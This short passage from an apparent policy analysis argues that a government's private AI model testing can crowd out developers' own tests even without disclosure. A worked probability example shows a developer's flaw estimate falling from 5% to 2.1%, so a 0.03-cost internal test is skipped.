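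Crowding-out is a poor reason for secrecy, since results that a government shares privately can also displace a developer's own tests. This can happen even if the government tells the developer nothing and simply doesn't object to the model. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 5% chance that its model has a severe flaw, and knows that the government would find such a flaw 60% of the time and object. If the government tests the model and doesn't object, the developer should lower its estimate to 2.1%. In the earlier example of a decisive internal test, the test's value then falls from 0.05 to 0.021. If the test costs 0.03, the developer no longer runs it, even though the government has published nothing that would inform the model's customers.
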